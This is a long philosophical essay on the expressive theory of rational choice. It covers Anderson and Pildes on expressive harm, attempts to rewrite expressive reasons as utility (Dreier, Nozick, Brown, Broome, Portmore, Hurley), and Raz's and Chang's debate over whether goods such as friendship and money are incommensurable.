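If acts can express bad attitudes, people may have grounds for complaint even when an act does them no other damage. Anderson and Pildes define an expressive harm as one a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. Suppose you find beer bottles on your lawn. You have the same litter to pick up whether a storm blew them out of the neighbours' bin or the neighbours casually tossed them there, but you have also suffered an expressive harm if the neighbours tossed them.

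Anderson and Pildes deny that anyone can add the two kinds of harm together and choose the act with the lowest total. They call the two kinds "incommensurable", meaning that no single scale measures both, though philosophers more often use the word in another sense. They argue that the harms can't be added because they enter deliberation at different points. We avoid expressive harm by acting on the right principles, and we look after people's other interests when we apply those principles.

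Their clearest legal example is from Richmond, Virginia. In 1970 the city was 52% black, and annexing neighbouring land reduced that share to 42%. The city then replaced citywide elections with wards, which gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers. The Supreme Court held that the new arrangement had no discriminatory effect, but that the annexation would still be unlawful if the city's purpose had been to discriminate. The case shows that American judges sometimes condemn an official act for its purpose alone, but not whether they do so because the purpose is wrong in itself or because such purposes usually lead to harm.

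### Expression and linguistic meaning

In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), the legal scholar Matthew Adler criticized the idea that the meaning of an official act bears on whether the act is morally right. A utilitarian can agree that officials should say whatever would best satisfy people's preferences, but Adler notes that their words then matter only for their effects.

Anderson and Pildes answered that Adler confused expression with communication. They described a judge who tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns what he did and then releases him without punishment. The public would conclude that the judge did not mean it, because condemning a crime takes more than saying the words. They made the same complaint about John Broome's review of Anderson's 1993 book.

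Adler denied having made this mistake in his reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism* (2000). He wrote that his article had dealt only with theories about linguistic meaning, and had neither analysed nor criticized theories about attitudes that people express in other ways. He agreed with Anderson and Pildes that the two sides had "failed to join issue". His argument therefore does not count against the expressive theory of rational action, and rebutting it did nothing to show that Anderson and Pildes's own theory is true.

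Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, quotes a more damaging criticism by two other legal scholars, Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman. They object that Anderson and Pildes explain what an expressive theory is without arguing that expression matters in its own right. Koppelman tries to supply that argument with a story about a racist and anti-Semitic king, Rex, who stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on his subjects' papers and fines them for walking in the parks. In the story, everyone regards Rex as an idiot, a private fund repays the fines, and nobody's self-esteem or social standing suffers.

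Koppelman thinks that Rex's subjects still have a complaint, because he insults them. He compares them to Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the US Supreme Court, whom some tourists once mistook for a lift operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story afterwards, but the tourists had still wronged him. Koppelman bases this on an idea from Rousseau and Hegel that people need and deserve recognition from one another. He says that he describes this idea without defending it. Like the hospital cases, the story of Rex will persuade people who already feel that something is wrong, but it gives others little reason to agree.

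### Blackburn's alternative

Blackburn agrees with much of what Anderson and Pildes want to say but thinks the notion of expressive harm is an unnecessary "mongrel". He begins by arguing that their account of groups looks inconsistent. They hold that a group has an attitude only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that a group has a belief only if its members have openly shown their willingness to accept it together. Yet Anderson and Pildes also hold that a group can express an attitude it is unaware of.

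Strudler replies that people can commit themselves by mistake. If he mishears "Amsterdam is ugly" as "Amsterdam is lovely" and says he agrees, he has arguably committed himself to something he doesn't understand. This is plausible but doesn't satisfy Gilbert's requirement of openness. Blackburn himself suggests that Anderson and Pildes could use a looser idea of commitment instead. In any case, the difficulty concerns only groups, because a single person needs no joint commitment to have an attitude.

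Blackburn's worry about interpretation applies to individuals too, since many different reasons can lie behind the same decision. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three editors must decide whether a paper is original, important and scholarly. Each editor thinks it fails on one count, but a different one in each case, so all three vote to reject it. Suppose the paper is about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and its author concludes that the board thinks work on Derrida unimportant. The author is wrong, because two of the three editors think the topic important. Two also think the paper original, and two think it scholarly.

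Blackburn therefore proposes a stricter test. We may attribute a goal or belief to a group only if we cannot credibly make sense of what the group openly affirmed without doing so. This test would let us attribute a racist goal or belief to a club that bars everyone living south of a river, if the people there are black, those to the north are white, and the river has nothing to do with the club's purposes. The teenagers with the car horn are different, because they were not acting on any principle about their neighbours. They failed to consider the neighbours, and could not have behaved as they did if they had respected them.

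Blackburn sees no need for a special kind of harm once we can say that people broke a norm of consideration. The norm may exist because breaking it tends to cause ordinary harm. Speed limits, for example, exist to prevent accidents, but the police don't have to prove that a particular speeding driver endangered anyone. The Richmond ruling fits this pattern, since discriminatory purposes usually lead to harm. Strudler objects that anyone who justifies rules by their consequences must be open to the possibility that a segregation law is among the best rules, and that this openness already shows contempt. But Blackburn's proposal doesn't depend on justifying rules this way, because he leaves open whether norms of equal respect rest on consequences or on something else, such as Kantian ethics.

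His proposal keeps much of the expressive theory, although it does not use the concept of expressive harm. A norm that requires the teenagers to take their neighbours' sleep into account is an expressive norm by Anderson and Pildes's definition.

### When fitting attitudes conflict

Suppose a woman has promised to sit with her mother, who is about to have an operation. Then a close friend who has just been in a car crash calls and begs her to come. The woman has good reason to love her mother and to care about her friend, but she cannot be in both places.

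Some apparent conflicts disappear when we look at the norms more closely. For example, love gives a son no reason to visit today if he is infectious. In a footnote, Anderson and Pildes add that a goal may be a good reason for an act only if the act has no unintended consequences that "ought to weigh decisively" against it. Norms also govern how a person carries out her choice. If the woman stays with her mother, she can express both attitudes by sending someone else to her friend, phoning that evening and going the next morning. She cannot justify staying at home to watch a film, or going to her friend because the hospital makes her queasy.

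Anderson and Pildes's principle that we should express the right attitudes toward people sets no priority among those attitudes. The woman might compare how badly each person needs her. A defender of the maximizing model would say that she is then ranking outcomes after all. Anderson could answer that love and friendship both involve attending to need, so she can compare the two needs without a scale that also covers dull afternoons and everything else she might care about.

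That answer doesn't work when two attitudes have no such consideration in common. If her friend refuses a treatment that would save his life, love gives her a reason to keep pressing him and respect gives her a reason to stop. Perhaps loving him well includes accepting his decision. If it doesn't, the expressive theory may permit either course, as Sen's account permits Ashraf to stop either attack. The maximizing model gives her no more guidance here, since its axioms require a complete ranking but don't determine whether she should rank pressing him above stopping.

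## Whether expressive reasons can be rewritten as utility

A defender of the maximizing model can accept most of what Anderson says about love, respect and admiration. The axioms place no limit on what an outcome includes, so the outcome of a hospital visit can include the visit itself, the visitor's affection for the patient, and what the visit means to them both. If the visitor ranks outcomes described this fully, she can do everything Anderson recommends and still choose the highest-ranked option.

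Consequentializing is philosophers' term for rewriting a theory of action as the maximization of some ranking by describing outcomes in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces it back at least to John Stuart Mill, who answered the complaint that utilitarianism was a doctrine for pigs by ranking intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier gave a general recipe, which is to count whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Dreier had moral theories in mind, but the recipe works the same way for theories of rational choice.

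### The last apple

In one of Sen's examples, a fruit basket with one apple left reaches a dinner guest. She would like the apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

No ranking of taking nothing, taking apple A and taking apple B fits both choices. When the basket holds only A, she takes nothing, so taking nothing must rank above taking A. When it holds A and B, she takes A although she could still take nothing, so taking A must rank at least as high as taking nothing. Economists call such choices menu-dependent, because how she chooses between two options depends on what else is available.

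The contradiction disappears if the description of each outcome includes what she leaves for others.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| She takes an apple and leaves another | 2 |
| She takes nothing | 1 |
| She takes the last apple | 0 |

A person who likes apples but cares more about not being rude might assign a utility of 2 to taking an apple when another remains, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple. She then takes nothing when the basket holds one apple and takes an apple when it holds two. A single utility function fits both choices and her reason for them.

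The same method works for anyone who always chooses something. We include the whole menu in the description of each outcome, then give a utility of 1 to whatever the person takes from that menu and 0 to everything else on it. She then maximizes utility whatever she does, so a table of these utilities would only list her choices. We learn something about the guest from her table because it includes only one feature of the menu, one that matters to her.

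### Commitment

Sen's "Rational Fools" distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Suppose you hear that someone is torturing a prisoner. If the news makes you ill and you try to stop the torture, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you try to stop the torture because you think it's wrong, you act from commitment. People who act from commitment may not choose what is best for their own welfare, but the maximizing model doesn't require them to.

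Sen later made a stronger claim, that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals at all. In his example, an airline passenger is enjoying the sunshine when the man beside him, who wants to play a computer game, asks him to pull down the blind. The passenger thinks the game is silly but pulls down the blind anyway.

It is hard to see how anyone could act without a goal of their own. *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005) suggests that Sen thinks this is possible because he seems to assume that people who act on their beliefs and desires can draw reasons only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Without that assumption, a person who acts from commitment forms a new goal, perhaps for one occasion only, that gives priority to another person's good. The passenger, for example, now wants his neighbour to be able to see the screen.

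This makes the passenger's choice easy to represent, but the new goal doesn't explain much, because he has it as a result of taking his neighbour's request as a reason to pull down the blind. An observer who knew every goal he had when he boarded might not have predicted what he did, and could add the missing utility only after he had acted.

### Symbolic utility and the burned ballots

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) to put the meaning of an act into the calculation directly. An act can stand for something beyond its effects, and Nozick lets some of the value of what it stands for pass back to the act. A man on a diet may refuse one biscuit because eating it has come to stand for giving up the diet. Nozick scores an act by its decision value:

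Decision value = a × causal expected utility + b × evidential expected utility + c × symbolic utility

The causal term weights outcomes by how likely the act is to bring them about. The evidential term weights them by how likely they are given the act, whether or not the act causes them. The weights a, b and c reflect how much each consideration counts. Nozick kept symbolic utility separate partly because it need not follow the expected utility formula. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success may have far more than a tenth of the meaning of a sure success.

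Suppose two business partners can each work or shirk. If both work, each gets 3, and if both shirk, each gets 1. If only one works, the worker gets 0 and the shirker 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by shirking whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both shirk than if both work. If cooperating also has a symbolic value of 2, working yields 5 when the other partner works and 2 when the other shirks, while shirking yields 4 and 1, so working is better either way. If the original payoffs were a thousand times larger and the symbolic value stayed at 2, shirking would be better again. This seems realistic, since many people cooperate when they give up little by doing so.

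Anderson argues against this kind of addition in "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of Preference" (2001), an essay on Sen's work. Her main example is voting. The philosopher Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, quotes her argument that someone who maximizes expected utility should stay at home if voting would inconvenience anyone even slightly, because one ballot has a negligible chance of changing the result. This doesn't always hold for altruists. If a ballot has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate would benefit each of a hundred million people by $100, the expected benefit of voting is $1,000. But the chance is far smaller when the election isn't close, and many people think they should vote even then.

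A theorist could account for these voters by giving voting a value of its own. Anderson objects that people would then value marking a ballot even if they knew officials would burn it uncounted, which nobody does.

Nozick could answer that marking a ballot for the fire doesn't symbolize self-government, so it has no symbolic utility. This gives the right choices, since people get the extra utility only when officials count the ballots. But it doesn't explain why counting should matter so much to a voter who is nearly certain that her ballot will make no difference. Hurley has a similar doubt about the theory that voters want to express support for a candidate. If expressing support has nothing to do with who wins, it is unclear why anyone should do it by voting.

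### Asking what "we" should do

Anderson's explanation is that voters ask what "we" should do, as members of a group choosing a government together. She holds that in such a group, whatever counts as a reason for one member must count as a reason for all. "My ballot won't change the result" fails this test, because if every member stayed at home for that reason, the group could not choose a government. It matters that ballots are counted because marking a ballot that officials will burn is not part of choosing a government.

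The business partners can reason in the same way. As members of a partnership, they compare plans for both of them and find that both working is better for them than both shirking. Each then works because that is his part of the plan, without any bonus for cooperating.

On this view, which principle it is rational to act on depends on whether people think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) argues on Sen's behalf that people who see themselves as capable of rational reflection and critical assessment already have enough of an identity to question self-interest, without the stronger practical identity found in recent Kantian theories. Even if that is enough, it doesn't tell a person which group to reason with. A nurse deciding whether to strike may get one answer as a member of her union and another as a member of the hospital staff.

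Anderson's argument is also compatible with much of the maximizing model. The partners rank joint plans and choose the best, so the partnership could have a utility function even if neither partner maximizes his own. A partner who works while the other shirks gets nothing, so each still needs some reason to expect the other to work too.

### Promoting and respecting

Anderson's partners still aim at the best result for the group, but other attitudes don't seem to aim at results. Suppose telling one lie would prevent two other people from telling equally damaging ones. To promote honesty you should lie, but to respect the person in front of you, you should refuse.

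Some pluralists use this distinction to argue that no maximizing theory can do justice to incommensurable goods. A doctor who spends her life on medicine does almost nothing to promote music or scholarship. If all goods shared a scale, she could claim that medicine does the most good overall. Without a shared scale, she can still respond properly to the goods she neglects by respecting them. On this view, people may either promote a good or merely respect it, but they must not violate it. The doctor may leave the library to others, for example, but she may not burn it down to make room for a clinic. The view needs a clear line between neglecting a good and violating it, and it gives little help to someone who cannot avoid violating one good or another.

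Consequentializers can reply to the case of the lies by letting the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Counting broken promises as bad doesn't explain why he should keep his, because two broken promises are worse than one. But if Abe is specially responsible for his own promises, he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. A bystander can rank the two outcomes the opposite way.

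In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore defends such rankings by arguing that our reasons for doing something derive from our reasons for wanting the world to go as it would if we did it. A father may have to choose between saving his own daughter and making sure that a stranger saves the stranger's slightly more gifted daughter. Even if the second outcome is slightly better impersonally, the father has more reason to want the first, and so more reason to save his own child. The rankings also allow for thresholds. Portmore thinks a person should refuse to commit one murder to prevent a few others, but that beyond some number the reason to prevent them is stronger.

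Hurley denies that reasons for acting come from rankings of outcomes, and thinks the claim seems obvious only because "bring about" has two senses. In the first sense, everyone who does something brings it about that they do it, so a woman who tells the truth out of respect brings it about that she does so. In the second sense, people bring about a result they are aiming at, and its value is their reason for acting. Every act brings about an outcome in the first sense, but this doesn't show that any act does so in the second. The woman is thinking about what she owes the other person, and her reason need not be the value of an outcome in which she is truthful.

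Motives raise a further difficulty. Hurley borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him, while a decent customer pays because she owes the money. If outcomes include only what people do, the two outcomes are equal, and the rewriting leaves out a difference that is fundamental in Aristotelian and Kantian ethics. If outcomes include motives, we can rank paying from respect above paying from convenience. But Hurley argues that this ranking has no independent content, because the best outcome is the one in which the person acts for the right reasons according to the original theory. The same dilemma arises with Anderson and Pildes, who always assess staying away from a hospital together with its purpose.

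Someone who aimed at the outcome "I pay from respect" would also be thinking about herself, whereas respect would direct her attention to the barista. A defender of the rewriting can reply that nobody has to consult the ranking when deliberating. The ranking may be correct even if people do better by ignoring it, just as people rarely fall asleep by trying to. This reply saves the rewriting, but the ranking then no longer describes how a rational person thinks.

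### Formal limits

The philosopher Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that some theories resist rewriting. He treats an outcome as an entire possible world and a moral theory as a rule that says which worlds an agent may choose from any finite set. A theory is consequentialist, in his sense, if exactly one complete ranking of worlds puts the permitted ones at the top of every set. He proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

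- **Agent neutrality:** the theory permits the same worlds to every agent who faces the same set.
- **No moral dilemmas:** the theory permits at least one world in every set.
- **Dominance:** if the theory permits x and forbids y in one set, it forbids y in every set that contains x.

These conditions produce a ranking on which y is at least as good as x exactly when the theory permits y with x as the only alternative. The ban on dilemmas ensures that any two worlds are comparable. To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that y is at least as good as x and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. The theory then permits x and forbids z when only those two are available, so by dominance it forbids z when all three are. It must also forbid y among the three, because if it permitted y while forbidding z, dominance would forbid z against y alone, contradicting the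 assumption that z is at least as good as y. It must then forbid x by the same reasoning, since y is forbidden and is at least as good as x. The theory therefore permits none of the three, which violates the ban on dilemmas.

Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition if a person cannot avoid breaking one of them. Theories that permit any act that is good enough can violate dominance. For example, a theory might permit an act if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. A person choosing among worlds with 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being may then choose 100 but not 80. If a world with 60 units replaces the one with 120, she may choose 80, although 100 is still available. Sen's guest also violates dominance if we describe her options only as an apple or nothing.

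Agent neutrality matters less here than in ethics. The condition excludes Abe's ranking, and Brown concludes that theories like Abe's give each person something different to maximize. But Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that agent-neutral value is consistent with constraints like Abe's. The maximizing model of rational choice doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because it never required people to share a ranking. For a single agent, only the other two conditions remain. One of them, dominance, is known to economists as a version of the weak axiom of revealed preference.

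Some successful rewritings also abandon the single ranking. On Portmore's view, a person may use her last painkillers for her own severe headache or for a stranger's mild one. He explains this with two rankings, one by moral reasons and one by all her reasons together. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Relieving the stranger ranks higher on the first and relieving herself ranks higher on the second, so she may do either. This is consequentialism as Portmore defines it, but not the maximizing model, which requires one complete ranking. Incomplete preferences are a separate obstacle, because describing the options in more detail doesn't by itself supply a missing comparison.

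Absolute prohibitions raise a different problem. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, a consequentializer can rewrite an absolute ban on lying roughly as a rule that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if one lie already has infinite disvalue, two lies are no worse than one, so the rule gives a person who must tell either one lie or two no reason to tell only one.

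Finer descriptions of worlds can remove violations of dominance altogether. Dominance applies to choices from different sets that share two worlds. If the description of every world includes the set from which the agent chose it, no world belongs to two sets, so no pattern of choice can violate dominance. Brown notices that agent neutrality similarly never applies if no world that I could choose is one that you could choose, because we never face the same set.

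John Broome shows in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the same trick can be applied to transitivity. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice can deny it by distinguishing staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. He then has four options, and his preferences among them contain no cycle. But anyone accused of intransitivity could draw distinctions like this, and then no preferences would violate the axiom.

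Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may draw his distinction if turning down the mountains really is cowardly; otherwise his preferences are intransitive. The guest may likewise distinguish the last apple from the others if manners are worth caring about, but she may not distinguish apples by whether someone sneezed in the next room. The axioms then constrain preferences again, but only with the help of a judgement about which preferences make sense, which is the subject of Anderson's theory.

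### The same choices for different reasons

Dreier thinks that a theory and its rewriting are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If so, maximizers and their critics have nothing left to dispute. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rewriting also works in the other direction. We can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by adding that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure minus pain. The possibility of rewriting therefore shows that a ranking can represent the choices, but it doesn't support maximizing over respect.

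Two theories can endorse the same choice but explain it differently. Suppose a woman keeps an ugly bracelet because it was a gift from a friend. We can represent her choice by assigning a high utility to keeping the bracelet, or we can explain it by saying that she values her friend. Only the second account leads us to expect a change if the two fall out. A defender of the maximizing model can accommodate that change by assigning different utilities to keeping a friend's bracelet and keeping an enemy's, but he needs to know about the friendship to see that the distinction matters.

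A consequentialist of Portmore's kind can include that explanation by saying that a person's value explains why we should prefer outcomes in which we treat her with respect, and that this preference explains how we should act. Hurley replies that such a consequentialist still subordinates others to his own ends, just as the gangster does. That seems unfair, since the gangster's ends have nothing to do with what the barista deserves. A better objection is that the preference may add nothing to the explanation. If a person's value is already a reason not to deceive her, we can explain honesty without mentioning a ranking of outcomes.

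Representing a choice as utility-maximizing does even less to justify it. A guest who loves snatching the last apple also has a utility function, and the axioms provide no grounds for judging the polite guest's choice better than hers. To show that the polite guest chose well, a maximizer has to explain why leaving the apple is worth preferring. Portmore accepts that his theory needs an account of what we have reason to want, but he offers no general one because he suspects that many basic considerations bear on it. Consideration for the other diners is presumably one of them, and it is also the reason Anderson would give.

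## Why some goods are not weighed against each other

A ranking of the options can explain a choice only if such a ranking exists. Raz and Anderson argue that for some goods it does not, because refusing to compare those goods with others is part of valuing them. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, since the failure of comparison is part of what makes these goods what they are.

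Raz and Anderson call two goods "incommensurable" when no comparison holds between them, which is what "incomparable" usually means. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, restates their arguments as arguments for incomparability and criticizes both. The two words apply to different cases only if, as Chang argues elsewhere, goods can stand in some relation besides better, worse and equal.

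### Money for a month apart

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines that someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Yet people give up companionship for a well-paid job in another city, and nobody is outraged when an employer proposes it. Chang describes similar contrasts. Many people would not let someone die for any amount of cash, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Most would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to carcinogens, but many accept higher wages for the same exposure at work.

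Raz argues that spending time away from a spouse for work differs from taking cash to stay away because the two acts symbolize different things. Work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people may balance them as they choose. Taking cash to stay away treats companionship as something for sale. Social conventions give the acts these meanings. The conventions also define friendship and marriage, so a person who doesn't respond in the expected way has some other kind of relationship.

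If people's refusal is to show high regard for companionship, they must believe either that companionship is worth more than money or that the two are incomparable. They can't believe that companionship is worth less. Nor can they believe that the two are equally good, because the refusal would then show just as much regard for money.

Raz has two reasons for rejecting the belief that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, people should be as ready to buy companionship as they are unwilling to sell it, and he thinks they are not. Anyone who gave up companionship for money would also be acting against reason, and he thinks most of us, on reflection, don't judge such people so harshly. We regard them much as we regard people who neglect their musical abilities to pursue something else. Their life, he writes, is "impoverished in certain respects, but enriched in others."

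Raz concludes that belief in incommensurability is "itself a qualification for having certain relations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends makes no mistake, as long as he realizes that he is incapable of having friends.

Raz expects that defenders of the maximizing model might say people care most about not directly exchanging companionship for cash, then about companionship, and then about money. Suppose these count for 4, 2 and 1. A married man scores 6 if he refuses the offer and 1 if he accepts. A rich and lonely man scores 5 if he keeps his money and 2 if he buys a companion. Both therefore refuse, as Raz says they would. Raz admits that such a ranking fits people's choices, but denies that it represents how they actually value the goods. Their choices alone therefore cannot show whether he or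 the maximizer is right.

### Whether friends must believe this

In Chang's version of the case, an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her close friendship with Eve. Chang stipulates that the money would go on luxuries such as a cruise or a new car. If it would pay for an operation to save her mother's life, the real comparison would be between Eve's friendship and her mother's life.

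Chang finds it hard to believe that judging her friendship with Eve to be worth more than a dollar would end the friendship. Suppose a philosopher asks someone whether friendship and money are comparable, and she has never considered the question before. Her answer can hardly determine whether all her past friendships were real. But if she were willing to sell a friend for a dollar, we could fairly say that she didn't know what friendship was.

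Chang also objects that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is incomparable with friendship, so it is unclear how believing this could express a high regard for friendship in particular. Someone may think that the careers of lawyer and clarinettist are incomparable without revering either. Chang suspects that the argument relies on a looser sense of the word, as when a critic calls a pianist's Chopin "incomparable" to mean that it is far better than anyone else's.

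Chang also doubts that people are unwilling to buy friends. Nobody can simply buy a friendship, because friendship grows out of a concern for the other person that payment doesn't produce. But if God offered a lonely man a shared history with a friend in exchange for his yacht, the man would do well to accept. Whether it is a mistake to prefer money also depends on what else a person has. Someone with the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries ought to pursue friends, if the chances of success are equal. Someone whose life is already full of loving relationships might reasonably pursue the luxuries. If Chang is right about these cases, neither of Raz's reasons shows that friendship isn't better than money.

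Raz's best reply is that the belief he means is an attitude rather than a philosophical opinion. He compares it to respect for another person, which people can have without a theory of respect. A friend would then only have to treat certain offers as out of the question. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) considers such a requirement. She imagines getting to know a stranger at a bus stop, and thinks that being willing to consider giving up that slight friendship for a million dollars would not make her incapable of friendship in general. With a close friend, considering the offer may be a betrayal, but friendships can survive betrayals and even deepen after them. So "incapable" is too strong, but the attitude may still be part of friendship, just as honesty is part of friendship even though friends sometimes lie.

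A more serious weakness of the reply is that a duty not to consider an offer does not establish whether the options are comparable. A person can have such a duty because she promised not to consider the offer, or because there is no time. A friend can rightly refuse to weigh Eve against a million dollars even if that comparison has a true answer.

Chang goes further and denies that any rule forbids weighing close friendships against money. Suppose someone offers her a million dollars to chop weeds in the Australian outback, knowing that the move will end her closeness with Eve. The work is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and teaches her nothing useful. Most people would think she does nothing wrong by comparing the job with staying at home. She finds no relevant difference between this and the billionaire's offer, so she concludes that comparing is permissible in both cases.

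The expressive theory suggests that the two cases differ, because anyone who accepts the billionaire's offer ends a friendship in order to get money, whereas the weed-chopper loses the friendship as a side effect of chopping weeds for money. Anderson and Pildes assess an act together with its goal, so they can condemn the first act without condemning the second. This supports a rule against selling friends, which Chang accepts, but it doesn't make friendship and money incomparable, because the weed-chopper has compared them.

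### Dependence on convention

If Raz is right, friendship and money can be incomparable for someone who takes part in the practice of friendship and comparable for someone who does not, even though both people are perfectly rational. There would then be no neutral point of view from which to ask how the two goods compare. Chang calls this "a mere shadow of incomparability" as philosophers usually understand the term.

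In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) argued that values can depend on social practices without being relative to them. He holds that some values exist only if people have at some time had practices that sustained them. For example, the kinds of excellence particular to Greek tragedy did not exist before the Greeks began staging tragedies. But once a value exists, it "bears on everything, without restriction", and it outlasts the practice that created it. A practice is necessary for such a value but not sufficient, so people can have a thriving practice and be wrong about its worth.

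This answers the suspicion that friendship is valuable only where custom says so, but it makes the relativity between persons harder to defend. If the value of friendship applies to everyone, it applies to the man who prefers money too, and we can ask how friendship and money compare for him. Raz could say that they are incomparable for everybody, but he would then need to show that the friends' belief is true, not just that friends must hold it. Two boxers may each need to believe they will win in order to fight well, though they can't both be right.

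Relativity matters less to the maximizing model, because a gap in one person's preferences violates completeness whatever other people think. But the husband in Raz's example doesn't seem to have such a gap. He firmly prefers refusing the offer to accepting it, which is all that completeness requires. His case counts against the idea that a preference between options must come from weighing the goods involved, though that idea isn't part of the axioms.

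### Comparisons that serve no purpose

Anderson wants a conclusion that holds for both friends and misers, and she derives it from her theory that things are good if it is rational to value them. On this view, neither a good's value nor its value relative to other goods is a further fact that our attitudes might fail to match. In "Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods" (1997), she argues that a comparison of two goods' overall value is true or false only if making it serves some practical purpose, such as guiding a choice or an attitude. Two goods are incommensurable when there is no good reason to compare them.

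Anderson uses the word in an unusual way. She thinks the claims that one of the goods is better or that they are equal are neither true nor false, rather than simply false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests "constitutive indeterminacy" as a more accurate name for her view.

Anderson thinks comparing goods is sometimes pointless. She calls ranking all works of art by their intrinsic aesthetic value "foolish, boring, and stultifying", and thinks it would appeal to snobs and prigs. Chang replies that even comparisons that sound silly can be useful. The judge of a youth art contest in New York may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway art, and a charity may have to choose between funding a performance of a Bach concerto and the display of a Picasso nude. Aesthetic merit can be relevant to such choices without being the only consideration. If every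 pair of works could figure in some sensible choice, then no two works are incommensurable by Anderson's principle.

Anderson could reply that the judge compares the entries by the standards of the contest, not by their overall value. She could also say that a merely possible contest gives nobody a reason to compare them. But then two incommensurable drawings could become comparable because a school announced a prize, though nothing about the drawings had changed. A pragmatist may accept this, but it is a serious drawback of treating the drawings as incommensurable just because ranking them would be dull.

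Anderson's second group of cases consists of choices that people can sensibly leave to whim or mood, such as what to do on a free Sunday. Chang replies that a person who may choose a dessert on a whim can still have good reason to compare the cake with the mousse, for example because one is more nutritious. But that compares them in one respect, and Anderson denies only that there is reason to compare their overall values. Chang also objects that Anderson's point would matter little, since philosophers care about incomparability mainly where a rational choice has to rest on reasons. It would matter more against the maximizing model, because completeness applies to trivial choices too. But people who leave Sunday to their mood may just be indifferent, and the small improvement argument offers a way to tell indifference from a gap.

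Anderson says that goods can play different roles in deliberation. In one of her cases, the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. She says that in ordinary moral thought, people ask what they owe their mother and what they owe their friend, rather than putting the two on a common scale and picking the more valuable. Filial love and friendship are different ways of valuing someone. In her terms, such goods have a status that calls for giving each its due, whereas commodities have a weight that people can add up.

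Chang thinks this argument's standard for comparison is too strict. Two things can be comparable without a common unit, and one can be better without containing more of anything. A friendship that is at least as good as another in every respect, and better in one, is the better friendship, even if nobody has measured either one. A Monet may have more aesthetic merit than a child's finger painting because its merit is finer. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, gives a political example. One society has basic liberties and enough wealth, and another is richer but has no basic liberties. If basic liberties matter more than extra wealth once people have enough, we can rank the first society higher without a unit that measures both freedom and wealth. Boot thinks comparison fails in some harder cases, where neither value is clearly more important and the options differ significantly in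 both.

Comparing goods does not commit anyone to maximizing them. Chang finds it obvious that a person who must choose between her mother's life and a friendship should give up the friendship, and says the reason is that her mother's life is more valuable. The person can accept this without thinking that she should bring about as many mothers as possible.

That explanation seems incomplete. A stranger's life is presumably as valuable as the mother's, but most people would think the daughter had a stronger reason to give up the friendship to save her mother than to save a stranger. As Anderson says, the difference comes from what she owes her mother. Chang can accept this too, because she allows options to be better or worse with respect to a person's duties. The daughter would then still rank saving her mother above keeping her friend, but only after working out what she owes to each. Anderson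 plausibly describes how the daughter decides, and the maximizing model can take the resulting preference as given.

### Higher goods

Anderson also describes what she calls hierarchical incommensurability, in which people say that one good is of a higher kind than another and refuse to call it "more" valuable. Chang thinks the higher good is simply better. Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) repeats that incomparability is symmetrical, while the relation between friendship and money seems not to be.

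Not every friendship is worth more than any sum of money. Chang imagines a strained friendship with her butcher, limited to forced pleasantries about politics and the weather, which is worth having but not worth more than a million dollars. She therefore proposes a relation between particular goods, which she calls emphatic comparability. One good is emphatically better than another if it is better and would remain better however much we improved the other by adding more of the same kind. For example, her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one.

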